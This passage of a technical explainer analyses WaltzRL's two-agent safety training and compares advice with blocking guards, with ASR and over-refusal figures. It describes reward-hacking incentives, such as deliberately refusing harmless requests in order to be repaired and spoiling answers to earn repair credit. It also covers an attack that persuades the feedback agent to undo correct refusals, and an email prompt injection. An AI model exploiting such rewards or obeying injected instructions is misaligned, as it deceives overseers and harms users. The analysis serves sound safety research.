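If the conversation agent fixes 80% of the flaws, the threshold is about 1/4. In stage 2, flagging earns $0.1 + 0.65qs$ and approving earns 0.1, so flagging earns more whenever the answer has any chance of being bad.

That policy is close to the best one for the quality of the final answer. Suppose a needless revision spoils a good answer 5% of the time. Flagging then raises the average final score if $0.8q > 0.05(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above about 0.06. But each needless flag also makes the user wait for a second answer, and the reward doesn't account for this delay. Deducting 0.03 for every flag would bring the stage 2 threshold to 0.03 / (0.65 × 0.8), or about 0.06. A larger deduction would also penalize the delay.

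Keeping the label reward on in stage 2 would have created the opposite problem, an incentive to approve everything. Zhang and colleagues turned it off because nearly all first answers become good as the conversation agent improves, and the feedback agent might overfit to the lopsided data. Suppose 90% of first answers are good. With the label reward on, approving everything would earn 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.325. Flagging everything would earn at most 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.65 × 0.8) = 0.177, even if the feedback agent always named the right flaw in the bad answers. With the label reward off, approving everything earns 0.100 and flagging everything earns up to 0.152. Turning it off therefore removes the incentive to approve everything but creates a weaker one to flag everything.

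### Why the two agents need separate updates

Zhang and colleagues state the pair's joint objective as maximising the sum of the two agents' rewards. Taken literally, this objective favours a bad first answer that is then repaired over a good first answer. With the stage 1 weights, a good first answer that the feedback agent approves is worth 1 + 0.35 = 1.35, while a bad one that it labels correctly and helps to repair is worth 1 + 1.00 = 2.00. With the stage 2 weights, used when both agents are learning, the totals are 1.10 and 1.75. If both agents learned from the sum, the conversation agent could gain by refusing every harmless request at first and then accepting the advice to answer it.

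Updating the conversation agent and the feedback agent separately removes this incentive. The conversation agent learns only from the score of its own answers, which is never more than 1. It gains nothing by writing a deliberately bad draft, and it risks a score of 0 if the revision fails. The feedback agent would benefit from worse drafts, but it can't influence the first draft because it only acts afterwards.

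### Difference rewards

In a team with a shared result, it is hard to tell how much each agent contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and DIR resembles an old solution to it, the difference reward. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) defines this as the difference between what the team earned and what it would have earned if the agent had done nothing. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give the formula as

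$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a))$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $\mathbf{u}$ is what all the agents did, and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is what all the agents except $a$ did. The default action $c^a$ replaces agent $a$'s own. If the default action is to approve the first answer, the feedback agent's difference reward is DIR, the revised answer's score minus the first answer's score.

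Difference rewards are usually awkward to calculate. The trainer has to pick a default action, a choice that *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes as potentially problematic, and then find out what would have happened if the agent had taken it, often by running an extra simulation for each agent. WaltzRL needs little extra work for either step, because the first answer is what the user would have received without feedback and the judge only has to score it.

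A medical system shows how the comparison can go wrong. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses several agents that each cover a region and another model that combines their outputs into a report. To measure one agent's contribution, the researchers removed its output and had the combining model write the report again. That model normally receives every agent's output, so the difference partly measured how well it handled a missing input. WaltzRL avoids this problem because its exchanges already end without a revision whenever the feedback agent approves an answer.

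DIR credits feedback for improvements that a second attempt would have produced anyway. Suppose that just asking the conversation agent to try again repairs 50% of bad answers, and detailed advice repairs 80%. DIR then credits detailed advice with an average improvement of 0.8, although the details contributed only 0.3. The feedback agent still earns more for detailed advice than for the bare request, so it learns to prefer detailed advice.

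Foerster and colleagues point out that any action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on that agent's action. This is true of DIR alone but not of DIR multiplied by the label reward. If the feedback agent mistakes a harmful answer for an over-refusal and the revision turns out to be safe anyway, the team gains 1 but the feedback agent gets no credit. If a false alarm spoils a good answer, the team loses 1 but the feedback agent isn't penalized.

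### Baselines

Subtracting the first answer's score also acts as a baseline. In policy-gradient training, the family of methods that WaltzRL uses, a baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains. Let $\pi(f)$ be the probability that the feedback agent writes feedback $f$ about a particular first answer, and let $b$ be that answer's score. Subtracting $b$ from every reward changes the expected update by

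$$-b \sum_f \pi(f)\, \nabla \log \pi(f) = -b\, \nabla \sum_f \pi(f) = -b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the rate of change with respect to the model's weights. The probabilities of all possible feedback always add up to 1, so the rate of change of their sum is zero.

The subtraction does change how noisy the updates are. Without it, the feedback agent would earn the final answer's score. When a good answer stayed good, the agent would earn 1, and training would make its feedback more likely even if that feedback was useless. These effects cancel out over many samples, but a training run has a limited number. With the subtraction, the same feedback earns 0, while feedback that repairs a bad answer earns 1.

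Foerster and colleagues use a more precise baseline in their method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). It subtracts the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

$$A^a = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u'))$$

$Q$ is a learned prediction of the total future reward. Suppose the feedback agent's usual advice would repair a certain bad answer three times out of four. COMA subtracts this average of 0.75, so a success earns +0.25 and a failure −0.75, while DIR gives 1 and 0. COMA therefore gives little credit for routine success on an easy repair. A simple way to approximate COMA's method is to sample several pieces of feedback on the same answer and subtract their average score, as GRPO would.

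Baselines with the same expected update can still lead to different results. Foerster and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft, with each agent controlling one unit. They compared COMA's baseline with one that estimates only how good the overall situation is. With three marines, the average win rate was 87% for COMA and 83% for the other baseline. With five, it was 81% for COMA and 71% for the other. COMA was also ahead in the other two scenarios, but the error margins overlapped in two or three of the four.

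### Potential-based shaping

DIR also has the same form as potential-based shaping, a way of rewarding progress during a task without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, roughly how promising it is, and adds a bonus whenever an agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \delta\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\delta$ sets how much later rewards count. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based bonuses leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, and that any other form of bonus can change them in some games. According to *SAT-MARL* (2020), the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, which would matter if the developers retrained the judge. Shaping can still make performance better or worse, since training may not reach a good equilibrium.

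$F$ equals DIR when $\delta = 1$ and the potential is the answer's score. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it covers a bonus added to an existing reward and DIR is the feedback agent's main reward. Still, the improvements over several rounds add up to the last answer's score minus the first answer's, so the feedback agent can't increase its total reward by making an answer worse and then better again.

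Multiplying by the label reward breaks this property. Suppose WaltzRL summed the stage 2 reward over two rounds. A feedback agent could spoil a good answer with a false alarm, earning 0.10, and then correctly flag the damage and get it repaired, earning 0.75. The total is 0.85, compared with 0.10 for approving the answer at the start. Without the label reward, the loss of 0.65 in the first round would cancel the gain in the second, and the agent would gain only the extra 0.10 for valid JSON. The one-round limit rules out this strategy in the published experiments, but anyone who adds more rounds would need to change the reward.

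### Why removing the subtraction raised ASR

Zhang and colleagues replaced DIR with the next answer's score, without subtracting the first answer's score. Average ASR rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, while average ORR fell from 7.6% to 6.7%. This seems puzzling at first, because the feedback can't affect the first answer's score, so subtracting it shouldn't change the expected update.

The label reward probably explains most of it. Because the formula multiplies everything by $R_{\text{label}}$, the subtracted term becomes the first answer's score times $R_{\text{label}}$, which depends on what the feedback agent writes. If the replacement kept the multiplication and treated an approved answer as its own next answer, the two rewards would differ only when the feedback agent correctly approves a good answer. Without the subtraction, that approval would earn an extra 0.65, bringing its stage 2 reward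 to 0.75, the same as for repairing a bad answer.

The next table shows how likely a flaw must be before flagging earns more than approving. As before, the conversation agent fixes 80% of correctly flagged flaws and spoils 5% of the good answers it revises.

| Reward | With the subtraction (DIR) | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 weights, multiplied by label reward | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Stage 2 weights, multiplied by label reward | 0 | 0.56 |
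| No label reward | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For example, without the subtraction, the stage 2 threshold is the value of $q$ at which the rewards for flagging ($0.65 \times 0.8q$) and approving ($0.65(1-q)$) are equal. Without a label reward, the subtraction makes no difference, as expected from the theory. With the label reward, removing the subtraction more than doubles the stage 1 threshold and raises the stage 2 threshold from 0 to 0.56. In stage 2, the feedback agent would then earn more by approving an answer with a 50% chance of being harmful than by flagging it, which fits the rise in ASR.

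The same reasoning implies that the feedback agent would miss more needless refusals, yet ORR fell. Fewer false alarms might have offset the missed refusals, if some needless revisions had been turning good answers into refusals. The fall could also be chance. Each ORR average comes from about 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 500 FORTRESS prompts, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about one percentage point. The 4.7-point rise in ASR, with a standard error of about 0.7 points, is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but differences between training runs could account for part of it.

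Evidence from mathematics supports the explanation. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to comment on solutions to maths problems, while a frozen model wrote and revised the solutions. Their critic also learned in two stages. In the first, it received a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether a solution was right. In the second, it received 1 if the revised solution was right, plus 0.2 for a correct judgement. When they replaced the revised solution's score with its improvement over the original, accuracy after revision went from 48.6% to 48.2% on the MATH test and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA, a gap of seven questions out of 254. Their formula adds the reward for judgement instead of multiplying by it, so subtracting the original solution's score does not change the expected update, which is consistent with the close results.

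### Why pay for correct labels at all?

A critic can learn to give useful advice without learning when to give it. An earlier method, CTRL, from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained a critic of computer code by running the revised programs to see whether they worked. When Xi and colleagues applied CTRL to maths with a 3-billion-parameter model, the critic judged 69.3% of MATH solutions correctly, compared with 82.8% for their own method. Accuracy after revision was 46.1% with CTRL and 48.6% with their method.

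In preliminary experiments on easier problems, Xi and colleagues tried three rewards that depended only on the solutions. The first two were the revised solution's score and its improvement over the original's score. Both made the critic too cautious. It learned to keep correct solutions correct but got few wrong ones fixed. The third reward was 1 for fixing a wrong solution, 0.2 for keeping a correct one correct, and 0 if the revised solution was wrong. That critic got more wrong solutions fixed but did not learn to stop making correct ones wrong. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either correct or wrong solutions and worse at judging the other kind.

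WaltzRL's stage 2 reward favors repairs even more heavily than the reward that produced the aggressive critic. It adds 0.65 for repairing a bad answer and nothing for keeping a good answer good. The repair bonus requires correct labels, but that requirement doesn't discourage the feedback agent from raising false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the label reward by training the feedback agent with a frozen conversation agent under each of the three rewards in the first table. All three produced feedback that improved more answers than it worsened. Labels were most accurate with the stage 1 reward, less accurate with the stage 2 reward, and least accurate with no label reward. This order makes sense because, with no label reward, the feedback agent earns 0.75 for a successful repair even if it named the wrong flaw. However, the stage 1 reward produced slightly less useful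 feedback than the other two. The two-stage schedule therefore uses the stage 1 reward to teach the labels and then the stage 2 reward to make the feedback more useful.

### What stage 2 adds

Zhang and colleagues also compared the finished system with one that had only been through stage 1:

| Measure | Stage 1 only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on WildJailbreak | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| ORR on OR-Bench | 35.1% | 9.9% |
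| Both labels correct, WildJailbreak | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| Both labels correct, OR-Bench | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| First answers flagged, WildJailbreak | 52.7% | 48.2% |
| First answers flagged, OR-Bench | 29.9% | 43.1% |

Stage 2 greatly reduced both errors, especially over-refusal. After stage 1 alone, the pair refused more than an untrained pair following the same protocol, which had an ORR of 18.3% on OR-Bench. The conversation agent was frozen in stage 1 and couldn't learn to refuse less, so any improvement had to come from the feedback agent's flags.

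The reported figures allow an estimate of what went wrong. Llama without any feedback refused 45.3% of the OR-Bench prompts. Assume that the frozen conversation agent's first answers did the same and had no other flaws. If the feedback agent correctly flagged refusals on $x$% of the prompts, it missed refusals on $45.3 - x$ and flagged wrongly on $29.9 - x$. Its labels were wrong on 41.7% of prompts in all, so

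$$(45.3 - x) + (29.9 - x) = 41.7$$

and $x$ is about 17. After stage 1, then, the feedback agent caught about 17 refusals per 100 prompts, missed about 28, and raised about 13 false alarms.

After stage 2 the balance was very different. The feedback agent missed at most 9.9 refusals per 100 prompts, because any refusal it missed went straight to the user. Its labels were wrong on 39.4 prompts per 100. If harmful first answers to these harmless prompts were rare, at least 29.5 of those errors were wrong flags, more than two-thirds of the 43.1 flags it raised. On WildJailbreak, the same calculation gives at least 25.3 wrong flags per 100 prompts (29.9 wrong labels minus at most 4.6 missed harmful answers), or just over half of the flags raised. A flag counts as wrong here if it disagreed with WildGuard, which makes mistakes of its own.

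After stage 2, the feedback agent missed far fewer refusals but raised more than twice as many false alarms on OR-Bench. The stage 2 reward would be expected to have this effect, because it rewards repairs and doesn't penalize needless flags. Improvement in the conversation agent's first answers may also have contributed, since a feedback agent that kept flagging the same kinds of prompt would then have been wrong more often. But that wouldn't explain why it flagged more OR-Bench answers in total.

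The false alarms seem to have done little harm to the final answers, since ORR still fell to 9.9%. One likely reason is that the conversation agent was also learning, and it lost reward whenever it let bad advice spoil a good answer, which gave it an incentive to ignore such advice. The main drawback is the extra time needed for a second answer, mostly on prompts that look risky. The feedback agent flagged only 6.7% of first answers to the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. It has little incentive to flag everything when almost every answer is plainly fine, and the KL penalty also discourages large changes in behaviour.

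## Does advice reduce both errors where blocking trades one for the other?

A blocker, or guard, is a classifier that replaces a chatbot's answer with a refusal when it finds something unsafe. It can reduce harmful answers, but it can only add to needless refusals. WaltzRL instead uses a feedback agent to advise the chatbot, so a false alarm usually delays the answer rather than replacing it with a refusal. An adviser can reduce both errors if good advice repairs more answers than bad advice spoils. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, WaltzRL had the lowest average rate of each error, although most of its advantage over a single trained model was in harmful answers. Later advice systems for agents that use tools have had mixed results.

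### The arithmetic of blocking and advice

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to a share $u$ of harmful prompts and refuses a share $o$ of harmless ones. A blocker catches a share $d$ of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks a share $a$ of the good ones. The new error rates are

$$u' = u(1-d) \qquad\qquad o' = o + (1-o)\,a$$

Even a blocker that makes no mistakes leaves $o$ unchanged, because it cannot turn a refusal into an answer.

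For an adviser, let $e$ be the error rate on one kind of prompt, so $e$ is either $u$ or $o$. The adviser flags a share $d$ of the bad answers and a share $a$ of the good ones. Revision repairs a share $f$ of the flagged bad answers and spoils a share $h$ of the flagged good ones. The new error rate is

$$e' = e(1 - df) + (1-e)\,ah$$

In an invented example, a chatbot starts with 20% harmful answers and 10% needless refusals. The blocker catches 80% of harmful answers and blocks 5% of good ones. The adviser also flags 80% of bad answers, and revision repairs 70% of those. It flags 20% of good answers, four times the blocker's false alarm rate, but revision spoils only 5% of those flagged. So $df = 0.56$ and $ah = 0.01$.

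| Helper | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Blocker | 20% × 0.2 = 4% | 10% + 90% × 0.05 = 14.5% |
| Adviser | 20% × 0.44 + 80% × 0.01 = 9.6% | 10% × 0.44 + 90% × 0.01 = 5.3% |

The adviser nearly halves needless refusals but leaves more than twice as many harmful answers as the blocker, because revisions sometimes fail to remove the harm, while refusals always remove it. In the adviser's formula, a blocker has $f = 1$ and $h = 0$ on harmful prompts, and $f = 0$ and $h = 1$ on harmless ones.

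Advice can also make a good chatbot worse. It lowers the error rate only if $e\,df$ is larger than $(1-e)\,ah$, which means $e$ has to be above $ah/(df+ah)$, or about 1.8% with the numbers above. A chatbot with an error rate below this would do better without the adviser.

### WaltzRL's results

Zhang and colleagues compared seven systems built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ASR column averages scores on WildJailbreak, the adversarial half of FORTRESS, and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. The ORR column averages scores on the hard part of OR-Bench and the harmless half of FORTRESS.

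| System | Average ASR | Average ORR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Untrained Llama with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Single-model training | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Single-model training with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Untrained advice | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Template feedback from true labels | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Llama Guard 4 is Meta's 12-billion-parameter safety classifier. It checks the prompt and the answer, and if the classifier finds unsafe content, the program substitutes a refusal. In both pairs of rows, adding Llama Guard 4 lowers ASR and raises ORR, as the blocking formula predicts.

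Solving the two formulas for blocking gives the share of answers the guard must have caught. On WildJailbreak, for example, the guard cut the untrained model's ASR from 39.0% to 16.0%, so $d = 1 - 16.0/39.0$, or 59%.

| Share that the guard blocked | Untrained Llama | After single-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 59% | 45% |
| Harmful answers, FORTRESS | 73% | 63% |
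| Good answers, OR-Bench | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| Good answers, FORTRESS | 5.3% | 4.2% |

The guard caught a smaller share of the harmful answers that survived training, presumably because those were harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues point out that the guard also added more needless refusals to the trained model (6.3 points on average) than to the untrained one (4.1 points). This is partly because the trained model gives more answers that the guard can block. If the guard had blocked the same share of answers as it did for the untrained model, ORR on OR-Bench would have risen from 11.9% to 17.4%. It rose to 20.7% because the guard blocked a larger share. Training probably led the model to answer the more dangerous-looking prompts, which a guard is likely to stop.

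Compared with single-model training, WaltzRL lowers average ASR by 8.5 percentage points and average ORR by 1.0. The drop in ASR is large on both of the harder test sets, from 13.2% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak and from 22.8% to 6.2% on FORTRESS. The drop in ORR is about the size of its standard error and comes entirely from OR-Bench, where ORR fell from 11.9% to 9.9%. On FORTRESS, ORR rose from 5.2% to 5.4%, a difference of one prompt in 500. So training one model on the simple reward of 1 or 0 could have produced most of WaltzRL's reduction in over-refusal.

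WaltzRL also runs two models for every user, so the trained model paired with Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison. WaltzRL has a lower attack success rate than that pair (3.7% against 5.3%) and about half its over-refusal rate. But none of the baselines gives the single trained model a second attempt at its answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gain requires an adviser.

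A developer could use both advice and a guard. If Llama Guard 4 blocked the same shares of WaltzRL's answers as it did of the single trained model's, ASR on WildJailbreak would fall from 4.6% to about 2.5%, but ORR on OR-Bench would rise from 9.9% to about 19%. That might be worthwhile for a few very dangerous topics, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for everything else.

Untrained advice reduced both averages but made two results worse. ORR on the harmless half of FORTRESS rose from 6.0% to 7.0%, a difference of only five prompts in 500. The rise in ASR on StrongREJECT, from 0% to 3.8%, is more informative. Llama alone gave no harmful answers there, so $e = 0$ and the adviser's formula reduces to $ah$. The 3.8% therefore directly measures the damage from needless revisions. The feedback agent probably mistook correct refusals for over-refusals and persuaded the conversation agent to abandon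 them. WaltzRL's ASR on the same test was 0.3%.

### How many good answers do other guards block?

How often a guard blocks harmless content depends heavily on which guard is used and whether it sees only the prompt or the answer too. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on prompts alone. Llama Guard 4 correctly classified 94.2% of the harmful prompts but only 64.4% of the harmless ones, so a system that blocked every prompt it flagged would refuse more than a third of harmless requests. WildGuard correctly classified 89.1% of the harmful prompts and 91.7% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 blocked far fewer good answers in the WaltzRL experiments, where it could also see the answer, although those experiments used different prompts.

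*Safe responses matter* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, attributes over-refusal by guards to this practice of judging the input without considering the output. Its guard, OutGuard, classifies the answer from the model's internal states and refuses less without missing more attacks. This lowers $a$, but it can't lower ORR below the protected model's own rate. *FreoStream* (2026) also distinguishes between a model refusing by itself and a guard blocking an answer the model would have given. The problem is harder for the guards it studies, because they must judge an answer from its first part while the model is still writing the rest.

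Some guards now block few good answers even on tricky prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard that wrongly flags 4.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest. This is still a lot for a model that rarely refuses. If the model's own ORR on such prompts were 2%, blocking 4% of its answers would raise the ORR to 5.9%.

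The share of harmful answers caught varies even more. *TRACE* (2026) spreads its attacks over several turns of conversation. Adding the older Llama Guard 3 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the average attack success rate only from 74.9% to 55.1%, while full compliance with harmless prompts fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. This implies that the guard caught about 26% of harmful answers and blocked about 3% of good ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a text guard on Pixtral-12B, a model that reads text and images. The guard cut attack success from 45 to 0 for requests sent as text, but only from 60 to 59 for requests sent as images.

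### Why true labels repaired few over-refusals

In one of Zhang and colleagues' baselines, a program uses the judge's labels to give the conversation agent a standard one-sentence instruction, either to avoid unsafe content or to avoid over-refusing. This adviser flags every bad answer and no good ones, so $d = 1$ and $a = 0$. The new error rate is therefore $e(1-f)$, which makes the share of errors repaired easy to calculate.

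| Test set | Errors before | Errors after | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 39.0% | 10.6% | 73% |
| FORTRESS, harmful answers | 40.4% | 10.4% | 74% |
| OR-Bench, refusals | 45.3% | 28.2% | 38% |
| FORTRESS, refusals | 6.0% | 5.0% | 17% |

The last row is based on only 30 refusals, five of which disappeared, but the OR-Bench figure is based on several hundred. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each instruction requires. An instruction to stop over-refusing requires the model to write something that looks risky, and a model given no reason is more likely to refuse again. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that a model told to avoid unsafe content can always succeed by refusing, while one told to stop refusing has to work out which answer would be acceptable.

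The untrained feedback agent supports this. It was often wrong about which answers needed fixing, yet it brought ORR on OR-Bench down to 18.3%, well below the 28.2% that the true labels achieved. Even if it flagged every refusal, its advice must have repaired at least 60% of them ($1 - 18.3/45.3$). The conversation agent was the same untrained Llama in both cases, so the written advice must have made the difference. True labels did better on harmful answers, with an average ASR of 7.0% compared with 13.4% for untrained advice. Knowing that an answer is harmful seems to be mostly enough to fix it, but fixing a refusal also requires some idea of what to say instead.

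This comparison used only one form of template. A sentence such as "This request is harmless because it asks about film props" might repair many more refusals than a bare instruction, but writing such a sentence for each prompt is most of what an adviser does.

### When the adviser writes the answer

The published examples suggest how the advice works. In the exchange about disguising income, the revised answer covers the two subjects the feedback agent suggested and adds a few remarks on tax. In the environmental conservation example, the feedback agent drafted a reply, and the revised answer makes the same argument in the same order, at greater length. In the password-cracking example, the feedback agent only listed the kinds of content allowed, such as history and analysis, and the conversation agent chose the material.

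Zhang and colleagues call the dictated drafts emergent behaviour because the reward doesn't explicitly encourage them. Training would still favour them, since a conversation agent that tends not to answer has less to work out when the feedback already contains an acceptable answer. But if the conversation agent mostly copies, the feedback agent is writing the answers rather than advising on them. The system's answers are then only as good as those drafts, and the feedback agent is trained with a reward based on labels for harm and refusal. The vague reply about conservation shows the risk, since the vagueness was already in the draft. The revised password answer has a different fault, a garbled story about a 2009 attack by hackers "known as 'forum member'", and neither label covers accuracy.

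Dictation also affects security. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker has to jailbreak both agents to succeed. This is true when the conversation agent's first answer is harmful, because the feedback agent can then catch it. But when the first answer is a correct refusal, the attacker can instead try to persuade the feedback agent that the refusal was needless. The feedback agent may then write advice, or even a draft, that tells the conversation agent to comply. The conversation agent still has to go along with it, but it has been trained to take advice. A guard that only blocks can't cause this kind of failure. The untrained pair's result on StrongREJECT suggests that this failure can happen, and WaltzRL's 0.3% suggests that training mostly prevents it for ordinary harmful requests. Prompts written specifically to fool the feedback agent would be a harder test.

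### Does the conversation agent need to practise taking advice?

After each exchange, WaltzRL's training program picks one of the conversation agent's answers at random to learn from, either the first answer or the final one written after feedback. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that used only one kind:

| Answers used for training | Average ASR | Average ORR |
|---|---|---|
| First and final | 3.7% | 7.6% |
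| First only | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Final only | 5.8% | 9.2% |

The agent trained only on first answers never practised using advice, yet its system was just as safe and refused only slightly more. Learning to write good first answers therefore seems to matter more than learning to revise. The results with a frozen conversation agent also suggest this, since both errors stayed much higher when only the feedback agent learned. But advice still helped at the end of joint training, when final answers received notably higher rewards than first answers.

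Training did little damage to the conversation agent's other abilities, even though all the training prompts were about safety. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 68.0% to 68.1%, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, stayed at 37.0%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the strictest score rose from 42.1% to 43.8%. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 34.8% to 33.8%, a difference of two questions out of 198. The conversation agent took all these tests without feedback.

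When feedback is on, the main risk to ordinary answers is needless revision. The untrained feedback agent flagged 42.6% of answers to AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, and the win rate fell from 26.8% to 24.1%. WaltzRL's feedback agent flagged 6.7%, and the win rate fell from 26.7% to 26.0%. Spread over the revised answers alone, the loss is about 6 points of win rate for the untrained pair (2.7 / 0.426) and about 10 for WaltzRL (0.7 / 0.067), though the WaltzRL figure is based on very few answers. Training made needless revisions much rarer, but it doesn't seem to have made them less harmful when they happen.

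This improvement didn't come from more accurate labels on difficult prompts. On OR-Bench, both labels were correct for 63.9% of the untrained pair's first answers and 60.6% of WaltzRL's. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the trained conversation agent gives the feedback agent different answers to judge. A feedback agent that mislabels about four answers in ten would be a very poor blocker, yet the system that uses it as an adviser has the lowest average ORR in the comparison.

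### The cost in time

WaltzRL allows only one round of feedback, and fewer than half of first answers trigger it even on the hardest test sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it affects response time about as much as a guard does. That probably understates the delay, because the feedback agent writes out its reasoning before giving its labels, even when the answer is fine, whereas a simple guard returns only a short verdict.

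Suppose an answer takes 400 tokens and the feedback takes 150. Both agents are the same size, so they write at about the same speed. On everyday instructions, where 6.7% of answers need a second draft, the system writes 400 + 150 + 0.067 × 400 = 577 tokens on average, or 44% more than the conversation agent alone. On OR-Bench, where 43.1% do, it writes 722, or 81% more. The user also can't watch the first answer appear word by word, because the system might replace it.

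Giving advice before the first answer takes less computing time. In Huang and colleagues' system, a model called GuardAdvisor reads the prompt, labels it harmful or harmless, and writes a short explanation. If it labels the prompt harmful, the program adds the explanation to the start of the prompt before the chatbot answers. GuardAdvisor's running time is less than 5% of the chatbot's. The whole system added about 2% to 3% to the average response time when one prompt in a thousand was harmful, and 8% to 10% when one in ten was. The chatbot can also start writing while GuardAdvisor is still reading, and start again if GuardAdvisor labels the prompt harmful.

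An adviser that works this way doesn't receive the chatbot's answer, so it can't detect a refusal. Huang and colleagues say that their system substantially reduces over-refusal, but they support this with only two worked examples, a request for romantic fiction and a question about reproductive health. The gains they measured were in other areas. With GuardAdvisor's advice, GPT-4o-mini's answers to prompts with typing errors and other noise won 63% of comparisons and lost 34%. On questions that test whether a model acknowledges its limits, its answers won 69% and lost 28%. Advice from GPT-4o, a much more general model, made the answers to noisy prompts worse, and they won 39% and lost 59%.

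GuardAdvisor's training reward is also narrower than WaltzRL's because it gives no credit for advice that improves the chatbot's answer. GuardAdvisor earns 1 if its label is correct and its explanation agrees with both the label and the reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. This reward fixes a flaw in an earlier version, which counted matching keywords and let the model score well by labelling a prompt harmful while explaining why it was harmless.

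### Repairing part of an answer

Several other systems try to keep the good part of a faulty answer. *RAIL Guard* (2026) scores an answer on eight dimensions and, if the score is too low, has a model rewrite it using feedback on what failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains the answering model to correct itself. During training, a critic marks the words that break the rules to show the model how far to back up before continuing.

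*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often such local repairs succeed. A guard picks out the tokens that make a text unsafe, and the program rewrites only those. With the largest rewriting budget, the paper's LLaDA-Guard made 53.0% of unsafe texts safe on average, compared with 44.7% for Llama Guard 4. LLaDA-Guard's rate was 99.0% on XSTest, where a few words often separate a safe prompt from an unsafe one, but 15.1% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. If most of a text is harmful, changing a few words won't help, and blocking is the better choice.

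### Advice for agents that use tools

Blocking is especially wasteful when an attacker has contaminated a harmless task. For example, an agent summarising a user's emails might read one that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in a task or in the data an agent reads. A guard that stops the agent prevents the forwarding but also leaves the user without the summary.

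Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a system called TRIAD for this situation. Its guard checks each planned action and chooses one of three decisions: proceed, refuse or update. An update sends written feedback to the agent, which plans again, up to three times. Sun and colleagues trained the guard to imitate labels and feedback from GPT-5.4, so unlike WaltzRL's feedback agent it never earned a reward for improving a plan. These are the averages over four agents and two kinds of prompt injection:

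| System | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| TRIAD with an untrained guard | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| TRIAD with the trained guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained guard had the same three options but mostly refused. Training made it choose updates more often, which let through about five more attacks in a hundred and saved 42 more tasks. Whether the saved tasks justify the extra attacks depends on what the attacks could do. Five more leaked inboxes would be a lot of harm to accept for 42 summaries, but five more unwanted web searches would be little. The test also suits advice unusually well, since every contaminated task has a harmless part to save. On AgentHarm, which includes requests that are harmful from the start, the trained guard allowed somewhat more harm than the untrained one (a score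 of 13.1 against 9.9) but had a better combined score for helpfulness and safety.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) also found that correcting an agent's actions worked better than blocking them, in simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks. Its guard learned by reinforcement learning from what happened after each action, which is similar to WaltzRL's improvement reward. However, this requires building a simulator that reliably shows when an action has done harm.

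The strongest evidence against relying on advice comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave agents a model that predicts whether an action will cause trouble. In one version, the agent could ask for a prediction and ignore it. In the other, a gate blocked any action predicted to be unsafe and required the agent to revise it. The scores below, out of 100, are for office-style computer tasks.

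| Agent | Safety: no help | Optional advice | Gate | Completion: no help | Optional advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
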